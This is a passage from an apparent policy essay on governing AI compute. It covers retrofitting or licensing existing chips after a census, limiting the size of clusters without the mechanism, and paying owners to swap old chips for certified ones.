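After the census, owners could return some chips for the makers to add the mechanism. Others could receive a firmware update that requires a licence, if their existing security allows it. Inspectors could keep the remaining chips in declared data centres and limit the size of each cluster. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because large companies already avoid using them in data centres and a buyer trying to collect enough of them would attract attention. If necessary, they would ask distributors to show that a random sample had gone to ordinary customers.

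Members could also pay owners to exchange old chips for certified ones and destroy the old ones under supervision. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its Blackwell chips, so an operator short of electricity might accept a modest payment.

The parties should gradually reduce the permitted size of clusters without the mechanism, starting with the largest data centres, which inspectors can check most easily. Waiting for old chips to become obsolete would not be enough. They lose their value at the frontier within a few years, but 10^26 operations are the same amount of computation on any chip, and better algorithms will produce a more capable model from them each year.
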